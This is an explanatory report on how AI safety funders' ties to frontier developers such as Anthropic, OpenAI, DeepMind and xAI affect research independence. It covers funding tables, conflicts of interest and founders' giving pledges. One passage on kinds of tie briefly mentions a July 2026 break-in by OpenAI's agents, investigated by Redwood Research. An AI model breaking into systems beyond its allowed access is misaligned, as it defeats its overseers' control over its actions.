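# When AI Safety Funders Become Frontier Developers: Effects on Research Independence

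## Who pays for AI safety research, and what independence means

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Technical work includes testing what a model can do, studying how it works inside, and building safeguards that hold even when a model acts to evade them. Other work covers law, policy and the training of new researchers. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have their own safety teams. A few philanthropists pay for much of the work outside those companies, and several of them have also founded, financed or joined a frontier developer. People in the field disagree about how this overlap affects the research.

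In a small example of the difficulty, an early investor in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, helped fund a nonprofit that reviewed part of one of the company's risk reports in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The nonprofit, METR, tests advanced AI models and accepts no money from AI companies. It does accept grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $548,000 for METR. All the money in that round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its $124 million Series A, an early investment round.

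METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR pointed out that the most reassuring answer they could choose on the key question was a chance of "less than 50%", which covers everything from no risk to nearly even odds. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports to the contrary.

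Of the $548,000, $428,000 was a pledge to match other people's gifts, so only $120,000 did not depend on other donors. That sum gives a funder little leverage, so it is a weak reason to discount the review. A suspicious reader could still object that METR criticised the reasoning but endorsed the conclusion, which is what an investor cares about. The review alone cannot show whether the money influenced that conclusion.

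### Where the money comes from

The best public tally, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), leaves out developers' spending on their own safety teams. The bulletin, a running digest by a grantmaking platform, counts grants but not company salaries. Its shares are therefore shares of philanthropy, and the field as a whole may look quite different. In-house teams also have ties to the donors. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes these alumni as a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

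Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The table shows Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, and many of them are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
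| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
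| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Various |
| Sum | $566m | $1.85bn | |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed giving in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower 2025 total of $351 million, which covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using that total instead reduces Coefficient's 2025 share only slightly, to 69%. The same post gives figures of $168 million for 2024 and $352 million for commitments in August 2026 alone. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, is slightly more than all the other funders in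 the table combined gave in 2025.

The fall from 72% to 54% probably makes the field look more diverse than it is, because a new fund is not always a new donor. Moskovitz is paying $29.0 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, against Tallinn's $34.1 million, and both also gave to Lightcone Commons. Some money also appears twice, as when Coefficient funds an organisation that then makes its own grants. Coefficient's advice also reaches beyond its own grants. Its staff reported advising over 20 individual donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), and "dozens" in a later recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient has been open about all this. In the 2025 essay, its staff described Coefficient and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct the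 two organisations' blind spots.

The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in a frontier developer, went from nothing in 2025 to an expected one-seventh of the listed total. Manifund's $250 million figure is an estimate. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which includes biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. It had not published a list of these grants by November.

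Government funding is harder to total, partly because developers contribute to it. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and charities. Nobody has published how much each contributed. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. Outside government, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund of over $10 million in 2023 with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

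Individual donors mostly give through advisers such as Longview or through pooled funds, so the table already includes those gifts. Small direct gifts are a minor source of funding. Manifund's own platform, where anyone can back a project, had moved about $7 million in 2026 by the start of November. Much larger sums may come from developers' staff, since all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

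### Kinds of tie

Money is only one way for a researcher or a funder to have a stake in a developer's fortunes. These are the ties that come up most:

- A grant pays for work, and gives the recipient a reason to please whoever decides on the next one. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, had received $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.
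- Shares give their owner a financial interest in the company's success. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is one case; Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the body now called Macroscopic joined the same round.
- A board seat brings a duty of loyalty to the organisation, one reason why Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees. Advisory seats are a looser version: Ajeya Cotra, of METR's technical staff, is on the advisory board of an AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, which is a METR donor.
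- A job can matter before it starts and after it ends. Michael Belinsky, who led that programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.
- Family relations need no contract. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* sets out. (Transformer, a news site, discloses that Coefficient is its own primary funder.)
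- Donations from staff are private gifts by people whose employer the recipient may have to judge. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to them within limits; it now refuses them from employees of frontier companies.
- Free access to models is a payment in kind. Developers give METR large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which they normally bill, and METR uses them for its evaluations, research and engineering.

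These ties affect independence in different ways. A grantmaker can decline to renew a grant and a developer can withdraw access, so the recipient has something to lose by giving offence. Owning shares or having a spouse connected to the company carries no such threat, but it gives a person a lasting reason to hope the company does well and to find the argument that it is behaving responsibly a little more convincing than they otherwise might.

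Many ties are also indirect, and the importance of the intermediate steps is easy to overstate or understate. In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, twelve outside recommenders scored the applications, which made Tallinn's tie to METR less direct. But Tallinn decided how much to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

### Conflict of interest and bias

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. Coefficient Giving defines it for its own staff as an actual or perceived conflict between private interests and official responsibilities. A judgement is biased if it comes out differently because of the tie. A share register or a list of donors can show that a conflict exists, but establishing bias in a single case would require knowing what the same person would have concluded without the tie, which nobody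 can observe.

Institutions that deal with conflicts of interest routinely distinguish between having a conflict and producing a biased result. Under the MIT (2025) policy on outside interests in research, some conflicts must be eliminated, but the university can often manage the others so that the work continues with as little risk of bias as possible. Coefficient also has graded responses, from telling the other people who approve a grant, to bringing in an independent reviewer, to having the conflicted person step aside. Both policies would make little sense if a conflict proved that the result was corrupted.

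Neither criticism of a developer nor agreement with it settles whether funding influenced a review, but people who defend a particular funder tend to apply this only when it helps the funder. METR's criticism of Anthropic does not show that Tallinn's money had no influence, since a reviewer without that tie might have been harsher. METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but that does not show the money had influence, since METR gave reasons that an outsider can check. Funding can also bias an honest reviewer without their intending it, by making one side's evidence seem slightly more persuasive.

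Comparing many studies can reveal bias. If studies funded by interested parties reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies of the same question, the difference is called a sponsorship effect. The funding may not be the cause, because the two groups of studies may also differ in other ways.

### Three parts of independence

"Independent" research can mean at least three things: that the researchers chose the question, that they reached and published the findings freely, or that readers have good reason to consider the work impartial. These need to be assessed separately, because research can have one and lack another, and because each requires different evidence. Influence over questions shows up in the pattern of what gets funded. Influence over findings shows up, if at all, in comparisons between studies. Experiments can measure how much readers trust the research.

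A funder can influence which questions a field studies without altering anyone's results, by paying for some projects and not others. This selection effect is unavoidable when money is limited and is not necessarily sinister, but it matters more when one funder supplies over half the total funding and has also begun to decide which organisations should exist. Through Project Tailwind, which it launched in September 2026, Coefficient looks for founders to start new safety organisations and lists initiatives it wants to fund. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research directions it finds most promising.

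Once research is under way, the power to change findings or stop publication can depend more on the contract than on who funds the work. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic to see internal documents. Under the terms of the 2026 review, Anthropic could ask for redactions and had a general right to veto publication. An evaluator that had never received money from Tallinn would have faced the same veto. Anthropic used neither power, and METR says it wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

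Research can lose standing with readers even when the first two parts of independence are intact. Transformer reports that METR has turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". Turning down money to protect perceived impartiality leaves less for research. In policy work, funders who are not AI developers can also affect a group's standing. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from recognisably European ones, because a group's sources of money affect its influence. A European policy group could write the same paper with American money, but it would have a harder time getting officials in Brussels to rely on it.

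## Donors who became developers: DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI

DeepMind and OpenAI both took early money from people who were also paying for research on AI risk. One of those people, Elon Musk, later founded a third developer, xAI. The sums were small by today's standards, and the donors differed in why they gave and what they got in return.

### Thiel, Tallinn and DeepMind

DeepMind, a London start-up, found its first major investor through a safety researcher. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do, but few investors were interested in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's Demis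 Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel and his venture firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million. According to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Founders Fund got nearly half of DeepMind for roughly that sum in December 2010.

Thiel was also a large donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Top Contributors* page lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn. These are lifetime totals without dates, so it is unclear how much Thiel had given before the DeepMind deal.

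Yudkowsky also won over Tallinn in a four-hour conversation at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) reports that Tallinn then put money into AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat and hoped to steer it towards safety. He joined DeepMind's board, and LCFI, an AI research centre at Cambridge, lists him as a former director. But he invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind's shares.

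Thiel's fund held far more. It owned about 27% of DeepMind when Google bought the company in January 2014, based on the share counts in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Metz and colleagues give a purchase price of $650 million, which would make that stake worth about $178 million. Neither they nor Blockworks reports that Thiel invested for the sake of safety. In 2013, Founders Fund went back on a promise to invest another $10 million, and DeepMind nearly missed its payroll. Hassabis then became interested again in an email from Google.

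The safety terms of the sale came from DeepMind's founders, who insisted that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but refused the conditions. The ethics board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. By then the early investors had sold their shares and lost any say that came with them.

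Yudkowsky became one of the AI industry's best-known critics, and in 2025 he and MIRI's Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose argument applies to DeepMind as much as to its rivals. The Thiel Foundation is now a past donor to MIRI, but Tallinn has given within the last five years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money, has given another $3,372,000. MIRI has therefore attacked frontier developers while taking money from Tallinn, a shareholder in Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that critics remain independent when they accept such money, because Tallinn shares much of MIRI's alarm and has little reason to mind the criticism.

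### Musk's $10 million for safety research

Hassabis warned Musk about superintelligent machines over lunch at SpaceX around 2012. When Musk explained his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth, Hassabis pointed out that the machines might follow people there. Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing", according to *The control key* (2023). He made a profit when Google bought the company but was unhappy to lose his place in it.

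A year after the sale, Musk became the biggest donor to AI safety research in universities. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Tallinn paid for the event, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge existential risk centre that he had also co-founded and Musk advised. Afterwards Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a research programme aimed at "keeping AI beneficial to humanity" (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*).

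FLI set aside about $6 million of this for a first round and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, judged that too many good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. The money funded 37 projects. MIRI worked on aligning superintelligent systems with human values, Manuela Veloso's team at Carnegie Mellon on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre on policy. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how machines might learn what people value. Other grants covered autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI.

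A review panel chose the projects. Open Philanthropy's representatives sat in on its final meeting and thought the panel had judged the proposals on quality, without favouring either established academics or people already in the safety field. But the terms of the funding still affected which work got done. FLI had to spend Musk's donation evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so it could hardly fund any shorter project without leaving part of the budget unspent. Open Philanthropy's money eased the problem, and many applicants agreed to spread their projects over a longer period.

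FLI also told finalists that it was more likely to fund proposals for less than $100,000. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small grant sizes were part of the reason, though it never got to ask them. It thought this might also explain why so few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's frontier models. If this is right, the selection effect was unintended and unrelated to any donor's business interests.

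Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about its own dealings with FLI. As a partner, FLI was supposed to point out weak proposals, but it was also asking for money and so had a reason to make the applications look good. After the first round, Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's information had led it to expect. Neither organisation was a frontier developer, so this kind of pressure can arise without one being involved.

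There were also many personal ties among those involved. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the original account of Open Philanthropy's contribution, disclosed that a former head of MIRI worked for GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy. MIRI's head at the time, Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, one of them Helen Toner. Five applicants had links to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a GiveWell analyst who took part in the grant decision was a research associate. The copy of this account on Open Philanthropy's later website omits the list of ties, and the organisation has since changed its disclosure policy. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped review the first-round applications.

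### From OpenAI to xAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, within a year of his gift to FLI. He had fallen out with Google's Larry Page that summer over whether advanced AI would destroy humanity, and Metz and colleagues attribute the lab's founding to that quarrel and to his anger at losing DeepMind. OpenAI's stated aim was to fund non-commercial research that anyone could share. Its backers said they would spend up to $1 billion, as Lashinsky reported in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (2015).

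Most of that money never arrived. Tax filings show total donations to the nonprofit of $133.2 million through 2021, according to TechStory. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk gave $38 million of it. OpenAI (2024) gives similar numbers, less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. It also published an email in which Musk urged the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

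Musk's money gave him leverage for a while. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, and they and Musk began to plan a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and held back his donations during the talks. OpenAI published this account while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, but Metz and colleagues had already heard from four people that he tried to take control of the lab and tie it to his car company, Tesla. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the lost donations had left the lab with very little cash. The other founders still refused his terms. Musk left in February 2018, saying that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build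 one himself.

Musk, by contrast, testified that he kept giving because OpenAI's leaders assured him that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he decided only in late 2022 that they were breaking the deal, according to The Verge's *After I received these reassurances*. In May 2026 a federal court dismissed his claims against OpenAI because he had filed them too late. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026), and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

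In the spring of 2023 FLI organised an open letter calling on AI developers to pause for six months. Musk signed it, and the same year he launched xAI to compete with OpenAI. He may have wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up, but his record also fits a sincere fear of AI combined with a belief that he should be the one to build it, roughly his position since 2015. His signature doesn't establish which motive he had, because a general pause would have bound xAI as well.

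FLI, which Musk had funded, gave xAI a D in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a grading of developers' safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored higher. The first-round grants lasted three years at most and ended about five years before xAI existed, so none of the recipients had to judge Musk's company while his grant supported them. At least one of them, Christiano, was working at a developer, OpenAI, by March 2017.

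### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

That month Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid over three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, including research that made its systems more capable.

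Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for access to OpenAI. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and thought a close tie to one of the few serious AGI labs would be one of its best ways to increase work on AI risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and close study of future policy problems. The grant was much larger than any earlier one in the field. Its size rested on a bet that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

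Open Philanthropy also had doubts about OpenAI, whose founders had stressed spreading AI widely when it launched. Open Philanthropy thought this might prove dangerous, for example if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 it no longer saw a clear disagreement with OpenAI, but it expected new ones.

In the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before it was published. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs that mattered most. It did not name those advisers or say whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves, so readers in 2017 could not tell how it had handled the conflict of interest.

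Critics say the grant sped up a dangerous race and encouraged people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps by turning to investors sooner. The trial evidence suggests the money mattered more than some defenders allow. OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its target, and Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, was among the main donors. If it paid on schedule, its $10 million was about a fifth of OpenAI's income that year. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, far more than any donor had given.

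Much less is known about what the board seat achieved. People close to the grant have said that it led to good changes which they cannot describe for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot verify the benefits. The public record mostly covers conflict among the company's leaders. Amodei and several colleagues, unhappy with the Microsoft deal, asked the board to remove Altman, according to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. When that failed, they left and founded Anthropic. Karnofsky was on the board at the time, but Metz and colleagues do not report what role he played.

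Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021 because his wife's role at Anthropic had become a conflict of interest. Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and Tasha McCauley were among the directors who fired Altman, and both lost their seats when he returned a few days later. Toner did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board, so her removal should not be read as the end of a plan that began in 2017. It does show how little power a board seat gave its holder once the investors and most of the staff had sided with the chief executive.

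### Reid Hoffman

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, fits the pattern only loosely. He backed OpenAI from the start, later sat on its board, and covered salaries and running costs when Musk held back his donations. In 2017 he put $10 million into a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI at MIT and Harvard. In 2022 he co-founded another developer, Inflection AI, with Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. Hoffman had praised Suleyman's concern for the ethics and governance of AI in *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, when Suleyman joined Greylock, the venture firm where Hoffman was a partner.

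Hoffman funded outside research on AI and also helped start an AI company. But he backed OpenAI before he gave to the ethics fund, and the fund dealt more with AI's effects on society than with catastrophic risk. The two universities also had many other donors, so he had much less influence over them than Thiel or Tallinn could have had over a small institute like MIRI.

### How the cases compare

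Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy all said they wanted to be close to a developer in order to make AI safer. In each case, their influence shrank once the company found a much richer backer. Google's purchase ended the early investors' role at DeepMind, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment largely ended the donors' role at OpenAI. Tallinn had offered to support OpenAI's safety research, though he never put money in. He was disappointed in 2023 when labs he had backed would not sign the pause letter, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed".

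The donors differed in what they stood to gain. Thiel's fund made a large profit on DeepMind, in which Tallinn also held a small share. Open Philanthropy received no shares in OpenAI for its grant, so its conflict of interest came from friendships, family ties and the wish to see its largest grant in the field succeed. Musk's case is unusual because by the time he owned a frontier developer, he had become an opponent of OpenAI, which he had helped to start. A group that wanted to please him after 2018 would have had reason to be harsh about OpenAI and, from 2023, lenient towards xAI.

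The donors had mostly made their money outside AI, in companies such as PayPal, Skype and Facebook. MIRI and the researchers whom FLI funded in 2015 could therefore criticise DeepMind or OpenAI without threatening the fortunes that paid for their work.

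## Anthropic: safety funders as investors, staff as future funders

Anthropic has started to end the separation between donors' fortunes and the companies under study. Several of its first investors were already funding AI risk research, and its founders and staff now own shares that could make them some of the field's largest donors. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026, but most of its staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027. Estimates of their giving therefore still depend on promises and a volatile share price.

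### The first investors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020, and Anthropic announced its $124 million Series A in May 2021. It planned to spend the money on research into AI systems that people could steer and interpret, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected to concentrate on research for the time being. A donor who wanted more safety research could see buying shares as much like making a grant, but with some chance of getting the money back.

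Anthropic did not say how much each investor put in. Tallinn led the round, and lead investors usually contribute 30% to 80% of the total, according to a guide cited in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). That would be between $37 million and $99 million for Tallinn, but Anthropic was not a typical start-up, so the real figure could lie outside that range.

Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, a Series B that Anthropic announced in 2022, when it had about 40 staff. Tallinn and Macroscopic both invested again. The round raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. FTX paid $500 million of that, about 86%. In return it received 8% of the company, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet.

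Bankman-Fried was also a safety funder. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund promised grants to many nonprofits associated with effective altruism, which urges people to give where their money will do the most good. For part of 2022, a safety group with a Future Fund grant was therefore funded by a donor whose company owned a large stake in Anthropic. The stake gave him less power over Anthropic than the amount invested suggests. Venture investors normally insist on board seats to protect a risky investment, as Fan and Nguyen explain, but FTX's shares reportedly carried no votes.

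FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its stake passed to the people managing the bankruptcy. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that the stake sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. Unchained's more precise account, based on court documents, gives $884 million as the price of two-thirds of the stake, which values the whole at about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a company aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates, which took nearly $500 million of shares, and the second largest was the trading firm Jane Street. Shares that a safety donor had bought thus went to investors with no particular connection to safety research.

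The collapse hurt nonprofits that had counted on Future Fund grants, and some had to return money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nonprofits would not face the same risk of having to return donations from Anthropic's staff. The staff earned their shares legitimately, so creditors would have no claim on past gifts even if the whole industry crashed. A crash could still wipe out gifts that donors had promised but not yet made.

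In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They have not disclosed which nonprofit. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a weaker source, puts the stake at $500 million. If that is roughly right and the nonprofit has kept the shares, they are probably worth $2 billion or more today, because Anthropic's valuation has about quadrupled since February 2026 alone. The couple are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which expects to spend about half that amount on AI safety this year.

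Giving the shares away ended the couple's personal financial interest, but an institutional one may remain. A nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has more to spend when the price rises, and if it also funds AI safety work, its grantees benefit too. Outsiders cannot tell whether this applies to Coefficient or its grantees without knowing which nonprofit received the shares.

Macroscopic may be a clearer example of this. It invested in both of Anthropic's early funding rounds, and Manifund expects Macroscopic's AI safety giving to more than triple in 2026. If Macroscopic has kept its Anthropic shares, their gains could explain the increase.

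### From funder to board member and employee

Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI and later led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board while he was a grantmaker. He resigned in 2024 to keep doing policy work, because the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's advocacy on AI policy. In 2017, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had treated a seat on the board of OpenAI, now Anthropic's rival, as one of the main things its $30 million would buy.

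Some observers thought he had made the wrong choice. They argued that Open Philanthropy could easily have found another grantmaker with similar views, but few people with his concerns would ever get a vote on a frontier developer's board. One critic also doubted that there was a real conflict, saying that if a director could not call for strict regulation without embarrassing Anthropic, something was wrong at Anthropic. This underrates the policy problem, because a legislator who hears a grantmaker recommend rules for AI companies has good reason to ask whether that person also owes a duty to one of them.

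His departure probably meant little loss of influence, because the seat was due to pass within months to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and now elect a majority of its board.

Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy the same spring but stayed on its board. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking but that people still thought he did. He wanted to get away from the power funders have over the people around them, and he thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from clearer separation, given his marriage to Anthropic's president.

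One reader asked whether the conflict would become worse at a think tank that advises on national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most to lose financially from a pause in AI development, and suggested that selling the shares might reduce the problem. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all of them, that the decision was hers, and that the shares came with voting rights that mattered to how the company was run. He added that selling them would change little, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. "I have a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away," he concluded, and he left readers to decide how much weight to give it.

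He also argued that his advice went against his financial interests. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he expected nearly everything he advocated to lower the value of the shares, if it had any effect. That argument is reasonable for a pause but harder to assess for milder measures such as safety standards, which can help a company that already meets them and burden rivals that do not.

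Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, about nine months after leaving Open Philanthropy. Mathews and Goldman found that the company had not announced the appointment. He reported to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The work was close to his research during his last year at Open Philanthropy and then at Carnegie, where he studied which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a catastrophe, how to spot them early and what protection they would require. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, later joined Anthropic too.

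Karnofsky's position is in one respect easier to judge now, since nobody mistakes an Anthropic employee for a neutral adviser. The work he did before he joined is harder to judge, because people reading his proposals in 2023 or 2024 could not have known that he would soon be applying similar ideas inside a developer, and perhaps he could not have known either. Disclosing an author's present ties, including a marriage, does not tell readers about a future employer.

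By February 2026 Karnofsky was leading a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Transformer reports that the new version recommends outside reviews of developers' safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky pointed out that many of his colleagues move in the same social circles as the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer could therefore meet the requirement while getting much of its budget from Anthropic shareholders.

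### Pledges, matching and the Public Benefit Fund

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The price reached $111.50 when trading opened the next day, but fell to $87.64 by the close of the third session.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Transformer had estimated it at $37.8 billion in March, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimated it at $79.4 billion in October. The pledge grew because the shares became more valuable, without any new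 commitment from the founders. Each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion.

The pledge is not legally binding, though a founder who broke it would face embarrassment. Anthropic told investors that the founders' promises were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much, or to whom they will give. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

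Even a founder who keeps the promise in full will have a large stake in Anthropic's future. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration document for the listing, a firm set up by the founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Sataua explains that a founder remains a member of that firm by keeping 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help decide how to cast the special share's votes.

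This weakens one of the reasons Karnofsky gave in 2024 for his wife keeping her shares, because she can now give away nearly all of them and still take part in that vote. His other argument holds up better, because she would still be Anthropic's president and board chair.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the founders' votes do not give them control of the whole board. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders, with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might join forces against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model. Those founders and employees, who are best placed to fund outside safety research, would then also decide how much internal oversight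 the company keeps.

#### Staff gifts and the company's match

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, and about half of them take part in its donation programme. For each share pledged, the company adds three for longer-serving staff and one for newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add $53 billion, at $95 a share.

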